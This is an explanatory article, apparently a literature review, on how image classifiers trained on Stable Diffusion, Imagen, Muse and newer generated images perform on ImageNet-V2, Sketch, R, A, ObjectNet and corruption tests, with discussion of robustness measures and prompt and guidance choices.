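# How image classifiers trained on generated images perform on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and corruption tests

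## The test sets, the measures and the ways of training on generated images

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. For more than a decade, the usual list has come from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into categories such as "pirate ship" and "lorikeet". The common version, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Developers keep the validation images out of training and use them to measure accuracy.

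High accuracy on those validation photographs does not carry over to other kinds of pictures. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, cite a 50% reduction in performance when a ResNet-101, a standard neural network for this task, classifies sketches of the same objects. Researchers have built extra test sets to measure such losses, some containing drawings, some awkward photographs, and others ordinary photographs with noise or blur added.

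Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which turn a written description into a picture, became a new source of training data in 2022. A researcher can enter the name of a class, generate as many pictures as the budget allows, and train a classifier on them with or without real photographs. The gains on the extra test sets have been uneven. When Bansal and Grover added generated images to the real ones, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on sketches and other artistic renditions, but by only about 1 point on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual positions. Most experiments of this kind date from 2022 to 2024 and used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 or Google's Imagen and Muse, which newer generators have since overtaken.

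### The test sets

| Test set | Content | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Web photographs from the same source as the training set | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, same collection procedure | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | about 50,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions | 30,000 | 200 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 7,500 | 200 |
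| ObjectNet | Household objects with controlled background, rotation and viewpoint | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet |
| ImageNet-C | Validation images with noise, blur, weather or digital damage | 50,000 per corruption and severity | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-3DCC | Validation images with damage that follows the geometry of the scene | 50,000 per corruption and severity | 1,000 |

For a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, the in-distribution test set is the ImageNet validation set, which contains held-out images from the same source as the training images. ImageNet-V2 is the most similar test set. Recht and colleagues made it by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure to see whether published accuracies would hold on new photographs, and found that they dropped. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues,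 2020) plots 78 standard ImageNet models, all of which scored lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original validation set. A study cited in that paper found that people do about equally well on both sets, so bad labels or impossible pictures cannot explain the drop.

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R test classifiers on images other than ordinary photographs. ImageNet-Sketch has drawings for all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks and colleagues assembled, covers more media, including paintings, sculptures, embroidery, origami and video-game graphics. Most of these images keep the object's outline but may lose its natural colour and texture. A classifier whose training set includes some drawings has an obvious advantage on these tests. This matters for generated images because a text-to-image model produces cartoons as readily as photorealistic images.

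ImageNet-A contains only photographs. Its makers downloaded labelled pictures from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites, and kept the ones that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Because of this selection, called adversarial filtering, the standard ResNet-50 should score about zero. *Fake it till you make it* (Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues, 2022) lists 0.0% for the public PyTorch version of that network and 11.1% for a ResNet-50 trained with a better recipe. The shift is therefore defined by one network's failures, which makes it harder to describe than a shift to drawings, and scores on the set have an unusual relationship to a classifier's ordinary accuracy.

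For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues had people photograph household objects under instructions that specified the background, rotation and camera viewpoint, so a chair may lie on its back in an unexpected room. Ordinary web photographs mostly show objects upright and in their usual surroundings, and ObjectNet removes those cues. Classifiers that predict ImageNet labels are scored only on the 113 classes that the two datasets share. Taori and colleagues note that another researcher found possible labelling problems in ObjectNet, though a substantial drop in accuracy remained after he accounted for them.

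The corruption tests use damaged copies of the ImageNet validation photographs. ImageNet-C applies random noise, several kinds of blur, simulated snow and fog, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Some studies average over all five levels, while Bansal and Grover report only the most severe, at which their classifiers trained on real images average 20.5%. A corruption score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which levels it covers. ImageNet-3DCC makes the damage more realistic by estimating the distance to each part of the scene. For instance, its fog thickens with distance, whereas ImageNet-C lays a flat pattern over the picture.

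Taori and colleagues call the corruption tests "synthetic" distribution shifts and the sets of unmodified images "natural" ones. In their usage, "synthetic" refers to the test images, not to generated training images. The distinction is useful because success on one kind of shift does little to predict success on the other. Among the models in their study that had special robustness training or extra data, robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (r = 0.24) with robustness on ImageNet-V2.

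### From a class name to a labelled image

Both studies of generated training images mentioned above used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION, a collection of billions of captioned pictures scraped from the web. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. A second network starts with random noise in a compressed representation of the image and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the encoded prompt. A decoder then converts the result into pixels. Sariyildiz and colleagues ran 50 steps per image. New starting noise gives a new picture for the same prompt, so the number of pictures is limited only by computing time. Bansal and Grover needed about ten days on five Nvidia RTX A5000 graphics cards to make a dataset the size of ImageNet.

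Sariyildiz and colleagues started with the simplest prompt, the class name alone, but some names have more than one meaning. "Papillon" is a dog breed in ImageNet, for example, but the generator produced butterflies. The prompt "pirate ship" tended to produce illustrations. To address these problems, they added text from WordNet, the lexical database behind ImageNet's classes, using either the name of the parent category ("toy spaniel") or a one-line definition. In another variant, they placed each object in one of 365 kinds of scene, which made the backgrounds more varied but sometimes impossible.

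Bansal and Grover instead used 80 prompt templates, which are sentence patterns with a slot for the class name. They took them from the work on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. The list includes "a photo of a {class}" and "a blurry photo of a {class}", but also "a sketch of a {class}", "the origami {class}", "a plushie {class}" and "graffiti of a {class}". By a count of the published list, 34 of the 80 describe something other than an ordinary photograph of the real object. Several name the media that make up ImageNet-R, and Bansal and Grover connect their larger gains on sketches and renditions to these templates.

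The guidance scale controls how strictly the picture follows the prompt. At each step the denoising network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the generator combines them:

combined estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Here s is the guidance scale. At s = 1, the formula reduces to the estimate made with the prompt. Larger values push the result past that estimate, which produces crisp, typical examples of the class that look much alike. Stable Diffusion's default is 7.5. Sariyildiz and colleagues also tried 2, which made the images look slightly worse but vary more in pose and setting.

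The label of a generated image is the class named in its prompt, and normally nobody checks that the object is there. Bansal and Grover, however, asked 20 graduate students to judge a sample of 40 pictures, spread over real images and three kinds of generated ones. The students found the intended object in 86% of cases for images generated from class names and in 96% for real ImageNet images, but these percentages are rough because the sample was small. Sariyildiz and colleagues saw pictures with no foreground object, mostly when the prompt specified a background. They regard such errors as tolerable, and even as a useful source of randomness during training, much like the distortions that developers routinely apply to real images.

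Some variants use ImageNet photographs to generate the images. Bansal and Grover replaced the text prompt with CLIP's numerical summary of a real photograph in one variant, and in another added noise to a real photograph and then denoised it with the class name as the prompt. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for one pass over all 1.3 million ImageNet training images and their labels. The fine-tuned generator produces pictures closer to ImageNet's own than the base generator (the model as released) does. This helps ordinary accuracy but could hurt performance on tests designed to differ from ImageNet.

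### Three training set-ups

In synthetic-only training, the classifier starts from random weights and learns only from generated images. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way on about 1.28 million images, and it reached 42.9% accuracy on real ImageNet validation photographs. The generator itself had learned from a vast number of real pictures, so Sariyildiz and colleagues describe the procedure as a kind of distillation, in which one model's knowledge passes to another through the images it produces.

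Mixed training combines real and generated images. Bansal and Grover's main version pairs the 1.3 million real training images with an equal number of generated ones. Mixed training therefore differs from training on real images alone in both the amount and the kind of data, unless the two training sets are the same size.

Researchers can also pretrain a classifier on generated images and use real ones only at the end. A classifier has an encoder, which converts the picture into a list of features, and a final layer, which converts the features into a choice of class. Researchers train the encoder on generated images, freeze it, and fit a new linear final layer on real labelled photographs. With this protocol, the best model of Sariyildiz and colleagues reached 70.4% on ImageNet. They warn that this figure is not comparable with the 42.9% above, since real photographs determined the boundaries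 between the classes. The result is evidence that the encoder learned useful features, but it is not the accuracy obtainable from generated images alone.

### Measures of accuracy and robustness

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's best guess is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its five best guesses, so it is always at least as high. The two are easy to confuse in this literature. For example, the ResNet-50 trained only on generated images has a top-1 accuracy of 42.9% and a top-5 accuracy of 70.3%. Its top-5 score is close to the 70.4% top-1 score of the linear layer fitted to real images.

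The accuracy gap is accuracy on the shifted test set minus accuracy on the in-distribution one. It is normally negative, and close to zero for a robust classifier. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% under the shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The first looks more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14, but the second still classifies more of the shifted images correctly.

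Comparisons on corruption tests often use relative corruption accuracy, which is the average accuracy on corrupted images divided by the accuracy on clean ones. A classifier with 80% accuracy on clean images and 48% on corrupted ones scores 0.60. Like the gap, this ratio can make a weak model look good. A classifier with 40% on clean images and 26% on corrupted ones scores 0.65, although it misclassifies 74% of the corrupted images.

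Both measures ignore a regularity that Taori and colleagues documented at length. Among ordinary models, ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on a shifted set very well. A straight line, once the accuracies are on a suitable scale, accounts for nearly all of the variation on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). A new training method that raises ImageNet accuracy will thus usually raise the shifted score too, with no special robustness involved. Effective robustness is what remains after subtracting the expected score:

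ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the in-distribution test set, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy to be expected from an ordinary model with the same acc₁. Taori and colleagues fit β to standard models, which had neither extra data nor any training aimed at robustness. The formula for the baseline, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it out, is:

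β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

The logit of an accuracy x is ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and expit converts a logit back into an accuracy. The fit gives separate values of w and b for each shifted test set. Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and a one-point gain is harder to achieve near either limit than in the middle. The logit scale stretches both ends to account for this, and the models' accuracies fall close to a straight line when plotted on it.

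Suppose, as an invented example, that the fit for a shifted test set gives w = 1 and b = −1.39, which is −ln 4. The baseline then divides the odds of a correct answer on ImageNet by four. A classifier with 80% accuracy on ImageNet has odds of 4 to 1, so the baseline predicts odds of 1 to 1, or 50% accuracy, on the shifted set. A classifier with 50% accuracy on ImageNet has odds of 1 to 1, so the baseline predicts odds of 1 to 4, or 20% accuracy.

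| Training images (invented figures) | ImageNet | Shifted set | Accuracy gap | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 80% | 50% | −30 | 50% | 0 |
| Generated | 50% | 30% | −20 | 20% | +10 |
| Real and generated | 80% | 58% | −22 | 50% | +8 |

The classifier trained on generated images has the smallest gap and the highest effective robustness, but it classifies the fewest shifted images correctly. Taori and colleagues anticipated such cases and also defined relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. Compared with the classifier trained on real images, the one trained on generated images has a relative robustness of −20 points, and the mixed one has +8. Taori and colleagues propose that a useful intervention should score above zero on both measures, and in this example only mixed training does.

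The shape of the baseline matters a great deal for weak classifiers. A straight line in raw percentages that closely follows the same curve around 80% would predict about 3% for the classifier with 50% on ImageNet, and so give it an effective robustness of 27 points instead of 10. Bansal and Grover describe their baseline only as a linear function fitted to standard classifiers and don't mention a logit scale, so their values may not be comparable with those of Taori and colleagues. Shi and colleagues take up the deeper problem of using one in-distribution test set for models with different training data. A matched-accuracy comparison avoids the fitted curve by comparing how two models with equal ordinary accuracy perform on the shifted test set, as with the real and mixed classifiers in the table.

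### Why the number of classes matters

Many studies save computing time by using ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Classification is easier with fewer classes, partly because random guessing gets 1% right with 100 classes, 0.5% with 200 and 0.1% with 1,000. The larger reason is that ImageNet contains many similar dog breeds and bird species, and selecting 100 classes removes most of the labels that any given class could be confused with.

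In the results of Sariyildiz and colleagues, accuracy is much higher with 100 classes than with 1,000. Their ResNet-50 trained on the real images of ImageNet-100 scores 87.4% on the matching validation images, while the two ResNet-50 models they quote for the full ImageNet score 76.1% and 80.1%, despite having about ten times as many training images. On ImageNet-R, the 100-class model scores 58.4%, and the 1,000-class models score 36.2% and 40.6%. The gap also appears when training uses only synthetic images. With the same kind of prompt and a guidance scale of 2, accuracy is 64.8% on 100 classes and 42.9% on 1,000. A reader comparing a 100-class score from one paper with a 1,000-class score from another could easily attribute the difference to a better method when it comes from having fewer classes.

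A 100-class study also loses most of the shifted test sets. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 ImageNet classes, and only some of those fall within any selection of 100. Bansal and Grover's ImageNet-100 shares 19 classes with ImageNet-R and 13 with ObjectNet. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, chose a different 100 classes and had 35 in common with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A averages 37 or 38 pictures per class, so 35 classes contain about 1,300 photographs, few enough that chance alone can move a score by a point or two. Bansal and Grover do find that trends on their 100 classes resemble those on the full 1,000, which gives some reassurance about the direction of an effect but not its size.

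Within a single study, researchers can solve this by using the same classes on both sides of the comparison. Taori and colleagues compute in-distribution accuracy only on ImageNet validation images from the 200 ImageNet-A classes when testing on ImageNet-A, and from the 113 shared classes when testing on ObjectNet. Otherwise, an accuracy gap would mix the effect of the unfamiliar pictures with that of the shorter class list. Researchers must also choose whether a classifier trained on 1,000 classes can use all of its labels on a 200-class test or only the 200 that occur there. Restricting the labels can only raise the score, because it rules out only wrong answers.

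## Classifiers trained only on generated images

Sariyildiz and colleagues replaced all 126,689 training photographs in ImageNet-100 with images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, keeping the number of images in each class the same. They trained one ResNet-50 on the real photographs and others on generated images, all from random weights and with the same settings, and scored every network on real test images.

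The training settings included strong augmentation, meaning random changes to each picture. The network trains on one large crop and eight small ones of every image, so it has to recognise objects from fragments. Compared with standard augmentation, this raises accuracy only from 86.6% to 87.4% for a classifier trained on real photographs, but from 28.4% to 43.1% for one trained on images generated from plain class names at the default guidance scale. A replication with standard augmentation would therefore probably find a much wider gap between real and generated images.

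### Results on 100 classes

The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. The ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A columns cover only the classes that those sets share with ImageNet-100.

| Training images | Guidance scale | Validation | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 87.4 | 82.5 | 39.1 | 58.4 | 25.6 |
| Class name | 7.5 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 29.9 | 51.7 | 8.8 |
| Class name | 2 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 13.7 |
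| Class name and parent category | 2 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 39.2 | 61.9 | 14.9 |
| Class name and definition | 2 | 64.8 | 65.0 | 33.8 | 51.4 | 14.0 |
| Class name, parent category and background | 2 | 63.1 | 62.0 | 38.7 | 64.0 | 21.9 |
| Class name and definition, 50 times as many images | 2 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 42.0 | 59.4 | 17.1 |

The classifier trained only on images generated with the plain class name as the prompt and a guidance scale of 2 scores 24 points lower than its counterpart trained on real images on ordinary photographs, but 2.7 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 5.8 points higher on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, it reaches about half its counterpart's score.

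Sariyildiz and colleagues give one figure per classifier, without error bars, so leads of this size could in principle be due to chance. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 drawings per class, or about 5,000 for the 100 classes of ImageNet-100. ImageNet-R averages 150 images per class and would share about 20 classes with a random 100, which gives roughly 3,000 images. The standard error of a single score is therefore about 0.7 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.9 on ImageNet-R. The lead on ImageNet-R is much larger than its standard error, but the lead on ImageNet-Sketch is less certain, especially since scores usually vary between training runs on the same data.

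Both leads depend on the low guidance scale. At the default of 7.5, none of the four prompts produces a classifier that matches one trained on real data on either set. With the plain class name as the prompt, lowering the scale to 2 makes the training images more varied, which raises accuracy by 20 points on validation photographs, 12 on ImageNet-Sketch, 12 or 13 on ImageNet-R and 5 on ImageNet-A.

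The choice of prompt has a less uniform effect. Of the four prompts, the one that adds the WordNet definition gives the best accuracy on the validation photographs at this scale, but the worst scores on drawings and renditions. Its scores are 8 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch and almost 13 points lower on ImageNet-R than those of the plain class name, enough to turn both leads into deficits. This may well be because definitions make the generator produce fewer illustrations.

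The real-data classifier loses about 5 points between the ImageNet validation set and ImageNet-V2, while classifiers trained on generated images lose about 1 point or none, and some gain slightly. They are still 20 points worse than the real-data classifier on ImageNet-V2. Their smaller drop is probably due to the validation set coming from the same distribution as the real-data classifier's training images, rather than to greater robustness. This gives the real-data classifier an advantage that it partly loses on newly collected photographs, and that classifiers trained on generated images never had.

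Of the changes Sariyildiz and colleagues tried, adding a background scene to the prompt helps most on ImageNet-A. When the prompt also includes the parent category, adding a scene raises the score from 14.9% to 21.9%. Validation accuracy stays at about 63%, so better general recognition cannot explain the gain. The same change adds 2 points on ImageNet-R and barely affects ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-100 probably shares about 20 classes with ImageNet-A, or some 750 photographs, which puts the standard error of each score at around 1.4 points, so a 7-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain suggests that part of the deficit on ImageNet-A arises because generated objects always sit in the middle of the picture, in their usual surroundings.

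Generating more images of the same kind helps much less than varying the backgrounds. Sariyildiz and colleagues also used the definition prompt to generate sets 10, 20 and 50 times the size of ImageNet-100. On ImageNet-A, the classifier trained on the largest set scores 17.1%, against 25.6% for the one trained on real data, and the top-5 scores show a similar gap (57.1% against 68.7%). These results don't support the paper's claim that the classifier "further rivals the baseline on ImageNet-A". It does no better than the classifier trained on the 20-fold set (17.8%) and clearly worse than the one trained on the ordinary-sized set with varied backgrounds.

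With the definition prompt, making the training set fifty times larger raises accuracy on renditions to 42.0% on ImageNet-Sketch and 59.4% on ImageNet-R. But prompting with the plain class name gives 41.8% and 64.2% with a set of the original size.

### What changes with 1,000 classes

On the full ImageNet, classifiers trained only on generated images lose their lead on drawings and renditions. Sariyildiz and colleagues compare their 1,000-class network with two public networks of the same architecture trained on real photographs.

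| ResNet-50, 1,000 classes | Validation | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, standard PyTorch version | 76.1 | 71.1 | 24.1 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| Real photographs, improved training recipe | 80.1 | 75.6 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 11.1 |
| Generated, class name and definition, guidance scale 2 | 42.9 | 43.0 | 16.6 | 26.3 | 3.6 |

Generated images are ahead only in the comparison with the PyTorch network on ImageNet-A, where adversarial filtering accounts for the 0.0%.

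Sariyildiz and colleagues attribute the change to the harder task, but the two experiments differ in more than the number of classes. The 1,000-class images come from the definition prompt. On 100 classes, classifiers trained on images from that prompt already trailed those trained on real data, by 5 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 7 on ImageNet-R. The paper does not report a 1,000-class run with the plain class name, the prompt that gave the clearest lead. The real-data baselines also differ. The 100-class baseline had the same augmentation as the classifiers trained on generated images, whereas the two public networks in the 1,000-class comparison each have their own training recipe.

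Holding the prompt fixed shows the effect of the number of classes more clearly. With the definition prompt and 100 classes, the classifier trained on generated images reaches 86% of the real-data score on ImageNet-Sketch. With 1,000 classes, it reaches 69% of the PyTorch network's score, or 57% of the stronger network's. On ordinary validation photographs, the share falls from 74% to 56% of the PyTorch network's score, or 54% of the stronger network's. Having more classes therefore probably hurts, but in this comparison it widens a gap that already exists at 100 classes.

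A likely reason is that the generator often produces the right general category but the wrong class. ImageNet separates fiddler crabs from rock crabs, and a male fiddler crab has one greatly enlarged claw, which most real photographs of the class show prominently. Stable Diffusion produced convincing crabs under both names, but the differences between the two groups of pictures had little to do with the claw, and the crabs' shapes and colours varied more than they would within one species. Sariyildiz and colleagues saw the same problem in many other animals and in fungi. A classifier trained on such pictures learns to recognise crabs but can't learn to tell the two classes apart. ImageNet-100 leaves out most of the similar classes, but with all 1,000 the problem lowers accuracy on many of them, and it also affects drawings of the same animals.

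The experiments with a refitted final layer support this explanation. Sariyildiz and colleagues obtained 70.4% this way, against 75.8% for the PyTorch encoder. On ten other datasets of subjects such as aircraft, flowers, food and textures, the encoder trained on generated images was slightly ahead of both real-data encoders, averaging 68.4% against 65.7% and 66.5%. The encoder can evidently pick up fine differences, and much of the trouble therefore lies in the link between names and appearances. This isn't conclusive, because the new layer also adapts to the look of real photographs. The refitted version has no published scores on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A, so it is unclear whether real labels would restore the lead there.

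### Larger sets and other generators

In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023), Fan, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on sets of 125,000 to 64 million generated images, each covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used a ViT-B, a transformer network that divides each image into small patches. They compared Stable Diffusion with versions of Google's Imagen and Muse, first testing 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance scale with 1.3 million images each.

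The best prompts combined the class name with a caption, as in "Tench, a man holding a fish". Fan and colleagues generated the captions by running BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, on ImageNet's training photographs. With Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 2, these prompts gave 55.0% on the validation set, against 47.8% for the class name alone and 45.1% for the class name with its definition. With captions, Imagen reached 61.5% and Muse 54.5%. Although the classifier's training set contains no real images, the captions carry information about what ImageNet's photographs show, so the generated images don't completely replace the real ones.

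To describe the effect of adding images, Fan and colleagues fitted a power law:

L(D) = L(D₀) × (D₀ / D)^k

Here D is the number of training images, D₀ is 1.3 million (about the size of ImageNet), and L is the loss on the test set. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class, so lower is better. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line with slope −k:

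log L(D) = log L(D₀) − k (log D − log D₀)

The line's height at 1.3 million images measures how useful a set of ImageNet's size is, and k, which Fan and colleagues call the scaling ability, measures how much further images help. Quadrupling the number of images would halve the loss if k were 0.5, but would reduce it by only 13% if k were 0.1.

On ImageNet validation photographs, the law holds for generated sets of 125,000 to 4 million images, though real photographs have a steeper line than any of them. The default settings, plain class names at a guidance scale of 7.5, give an almost flat line, so extra images barely help. Above 4 million images, the gains shrink for all the generators. Fan and colleagues suspected that the ViT-B was too small to benefit from more data, and with a larger network, ViT-L, the line did stay roughly straight up to 8 million.

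Fan and colleagues trained for longer on larger sets, with 95,000 steps for 1 million images and 285,000 for 4 million. Some of the improvement in the curves may therefore come from the extra training rather than the extra images.

The accuracies on the shifted test sets show where training on generated images works as well as training on real images. The prompts in this table are captions unless otherwise noted.

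| Training images | Millions | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.3 | 68.8 | 31.2 | 42.2 | 18.7 |
| Stable Diffusion | 1 | 45.3 | 19.5 | 35.7 | 7.2 |
| Stable Diffusion | 8 | 54.2 | 30.9 | 50.5 | 14.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 64 | 55.0 | 32.2 | 53.2 | 16.0 |
| Stable Diffusion, class names | 8 | 44.9 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 8.0 |
| Imagen | 1 | 51.1 | 19.6 | 39.4 | 7.9 |
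| Imagen | 8 | 58.7 | 27.3 | 51.0 | 16.4 |
| Muse | 1 | 44.1 | 27.9 | 43.3 | 7.7 |
| Muse | 8 | 51.0 | 35.6 | 53.2 | 15.7 |

The Stable Diffusion rows use a guidance scale of 2. The paper's results table also lists 2 for Imagen and Muse, but its appendix lists 1.5 and 0.3 as the values chosen for these runs.

Results on ImageNet-V2 resemble those on the validation set, and even the best generated training set stays 10 points behind real photographs. On ImageNet-R, classifiers trained on 1 million Muse images, or 2 million from Stable Diffusion or Imagen, outperform those trained on real photographs. ImageNet-Sketch requires more generated images. Muse passes the real-data score at 2 million, Stable Diffusion with captions needs 32 million, and Imagen is still below it at 8 million.

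The generated sets that overtake real photographs here are usually larger, since ImageNet has only 1.3 million training photographs. With 1 million images each, a classifier trained on Stable Diffusion images prompted with plain class names roughly ties with one trained on photographs on ImageNet-R (41.0% against 40.3%) but does clearly worse on ImageNet-Sketch (23.0% against 29.4%). Image for image, generated images are no better than photographs in this comparison, though they have the practical advantage that anyone can make more of them.

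With the 80 CLIP templates as prompts, 1 million Stable Diffusion images are enough to train a 1,000-class classifier that beats one trained on the full real set on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The number of classes therefore cannot be the whole reason for the lost lead in Sariyildiz and colleagues' experiment. At similar set sizes, the ImageNet-R score is 26.3% with Sariyildiz and colleagues' definitions and 41.0% with Fan and colleagues' class names. The classifiers and training recipes also differ, so the prompt cannot explain the whole gap, but on 100 classes the same change of prompt made a difference of almost 13 points.

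Classifiers trained on Imagen's images do better on ordinary photographs than those trained on Muse's, by nearly 8 points on ImageNet-V2 with 8 million images, but worse on drawings, by more than 8 points on ImageNet-Sketch. A generator's usefulness for ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness for sketches.

No generated training set matches the full real one on ImageNet-A, which gives 18.7% accuracy. The closest is a set of 8 million Imagen images, at 16.4%. That is slightly above the 15.6% that Fan and colleagues obtained from 1 million real photographs, so on this test set it takes about eight Imagen images to match one real photograph. With 8 million Stable Diffusion images, prompting with captions gives 14.0%, against 8.0% with class names. Varied backgrounds may again explain the benefit, since many captions describe a setting. The evidence is weaker this time,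 because captions also raise accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 9 points, and a generally better classifier should do better on ImageNet-A too.

Fan and colleagues then investigated why generated sets fall short on ordinary photographs. They used an existing ImageNet classifier with 86.2% accuracy to measure each class's recognisability, meaning how reliably the classifier identifies the class in generated pictures of it and avoids assigning it to pictures of other classes. They also measured diversity, the spread of a class's images in the classifier's feature space. Across classes, k rose with recognisability and had almost no relation to diversity. For bighorn sheep and spotlights, generated images beat real ones when the whole training set had fewer than 1 million images. Other classes barely improved, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the generators' failure to produce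 certain concepts.

The paper lists 40 of these poor classes for each generator. Tiger cats and vine snakes appear on more than one list. By a count of the lists, 19 of Muse's 40 classes are dog breeds, and none of Imagen's are. This difference probably explains some of Imagen's lead on ordinary photographs, since ImageNet has many dog classes. It also fits the crab example, although Sariyildiz and colleagues thought Stable Diffusion handled dog breeds comparatively well.

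### Newer generators

If poor rendering of particular classes is the main obstacle, better generators should reduce it. Text-to-image models have become much more realistic and much better at following prompts since Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer generators also produce better training data, comparing thirteen openly available models released between 2022 and 2025, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Flux, Lumina 2.0 and Qwen-Image.

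They chose 200 ImageNet classes at random and generated 500 images per class with each generator, or 100,000 images per generator. With most generators they used a guidance scale of 2 and 50 denoising steps, though the accelerated "turbo" versions needed only four steps. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on the real validation photographs of the same classes. They also trained three other kinds of network to see whether the result depended on the architecture.

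When the prompts were plain class names, classifiers trained on images from newer generators were less accurate on real photographs. Accuracy also tended to be lower when the generator scored higher on either of the two measures of prompt following that Adamkiewicz and colleagues used. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position, and CLIPScore measures the general match between picture and text.

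The decline also appears in object detection. Adamkiewicz and colleagues reused some of the images to train detectors, which find and box each object, with labels produced by another model. Average precision, the usual measure of a detector's accuracy, was 20.2 for real ImageNet images, 11.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), 6.5 for Flux-dev (August 2024) and 3.1 for Qwen-Image (August 2025).

A fixed guidance scale may exaggerate the trend. Fan and colleagues found that the best value was 2 for Stable Diffusion, 1.5 for Imagen and 0.3 for Muse, so one value is unlikely to suit all thirteen generators. It is hard to say how much this matters, because the effect of the scale varied widely in their tests. Imagen and Muse lost no more than about 3 points across the ranges tried, but Stable Diffusion with captions lost almost 15 points when the scale rose from 2 to 7.5.

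Adamkiewicz and colleagues ran several tests to identify what is wrong with the generated images. In each test, they removed some information from both real and generated images, trained new classifiers on what remained, and checked whether the gap between classifiers trained on real images and those trained on generated images shrank. If it did, the removed information was part of the problem.

To remove texture, they converted every picture into a depth map, which records the estimated distance to each point and so keeps shapes but loses colour and surface detail. To test texture without overall shape, they used a BagNet, a network that looks only at patches of 9 × 9 pixels. For every generator, the gap was much narrower with depth maps than with patches. So generated objects have roughly the right shape, but classifiers learn the wrong things from their surfaces.

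A second pair of tests split each picture into low spatial frequencies, which hold the broad areas of light and dark, and high ones, which hold edges and fine detail. Classifiers given only the low frequencies behaved much like those given whole pictures. With only the high frequencies, the gap between real and generated training data was larger.

Some detail is lost because many of these generators work on compressed representations of images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and decoded real photographs in the same way, without any generation step, and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy fell only from 73.0% to about 70% on unaltered photographs, but from 51.6% to about 37% in the high-frequency test. The losses were almost the same with the compression components of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux, so compression can't explain why newer generators do worse than older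 ones.

The variety of the images is a better candidate. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used CLIP to place real and generated images in a feature space, and drew a small neighbourhood around each real one. Density measures how many generated images fall inside these neighbourhoods. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. Suppose 100 real photographs of dogs show many poses and places, but 100 generated ones all resemble the same studio portrait. Density can be high, because every generated image lies close to some real ones, while coverage is very low.

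Many of the generators that did badly with class names had high density. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low on both density and coverage, which suggests that their images were unlike real photographs. Accuracy was highest when coverage was high and density was low. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also tested the reverse and found that a classifier trained on real images recognised generated ones comparatively well. Each generated image is a good example of its class, but the set leaves out most of the variation in real photographs of that class.

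This seems to contradict Fan and colleagues' finding that recognisability matters and diversity hardly does. But that finding comes from comparing classes from one generator with fixed settings, where the difference is how well the generator can depict a given class, such as a vine snake. When they compared settings instead, the most recognisable images were not the best training data. Images generated from plain class names at a guidance scale of 7.5 had a recognisability of 0.78, one of the highest values they measured, but gave only 31.2% accuracy. Lowering the scale to 2 reduced recognisability to 0.60 but raised accuracy to 47.8%. Newer generators seem to produce clearer but less varied images, as a high guidance scale does.

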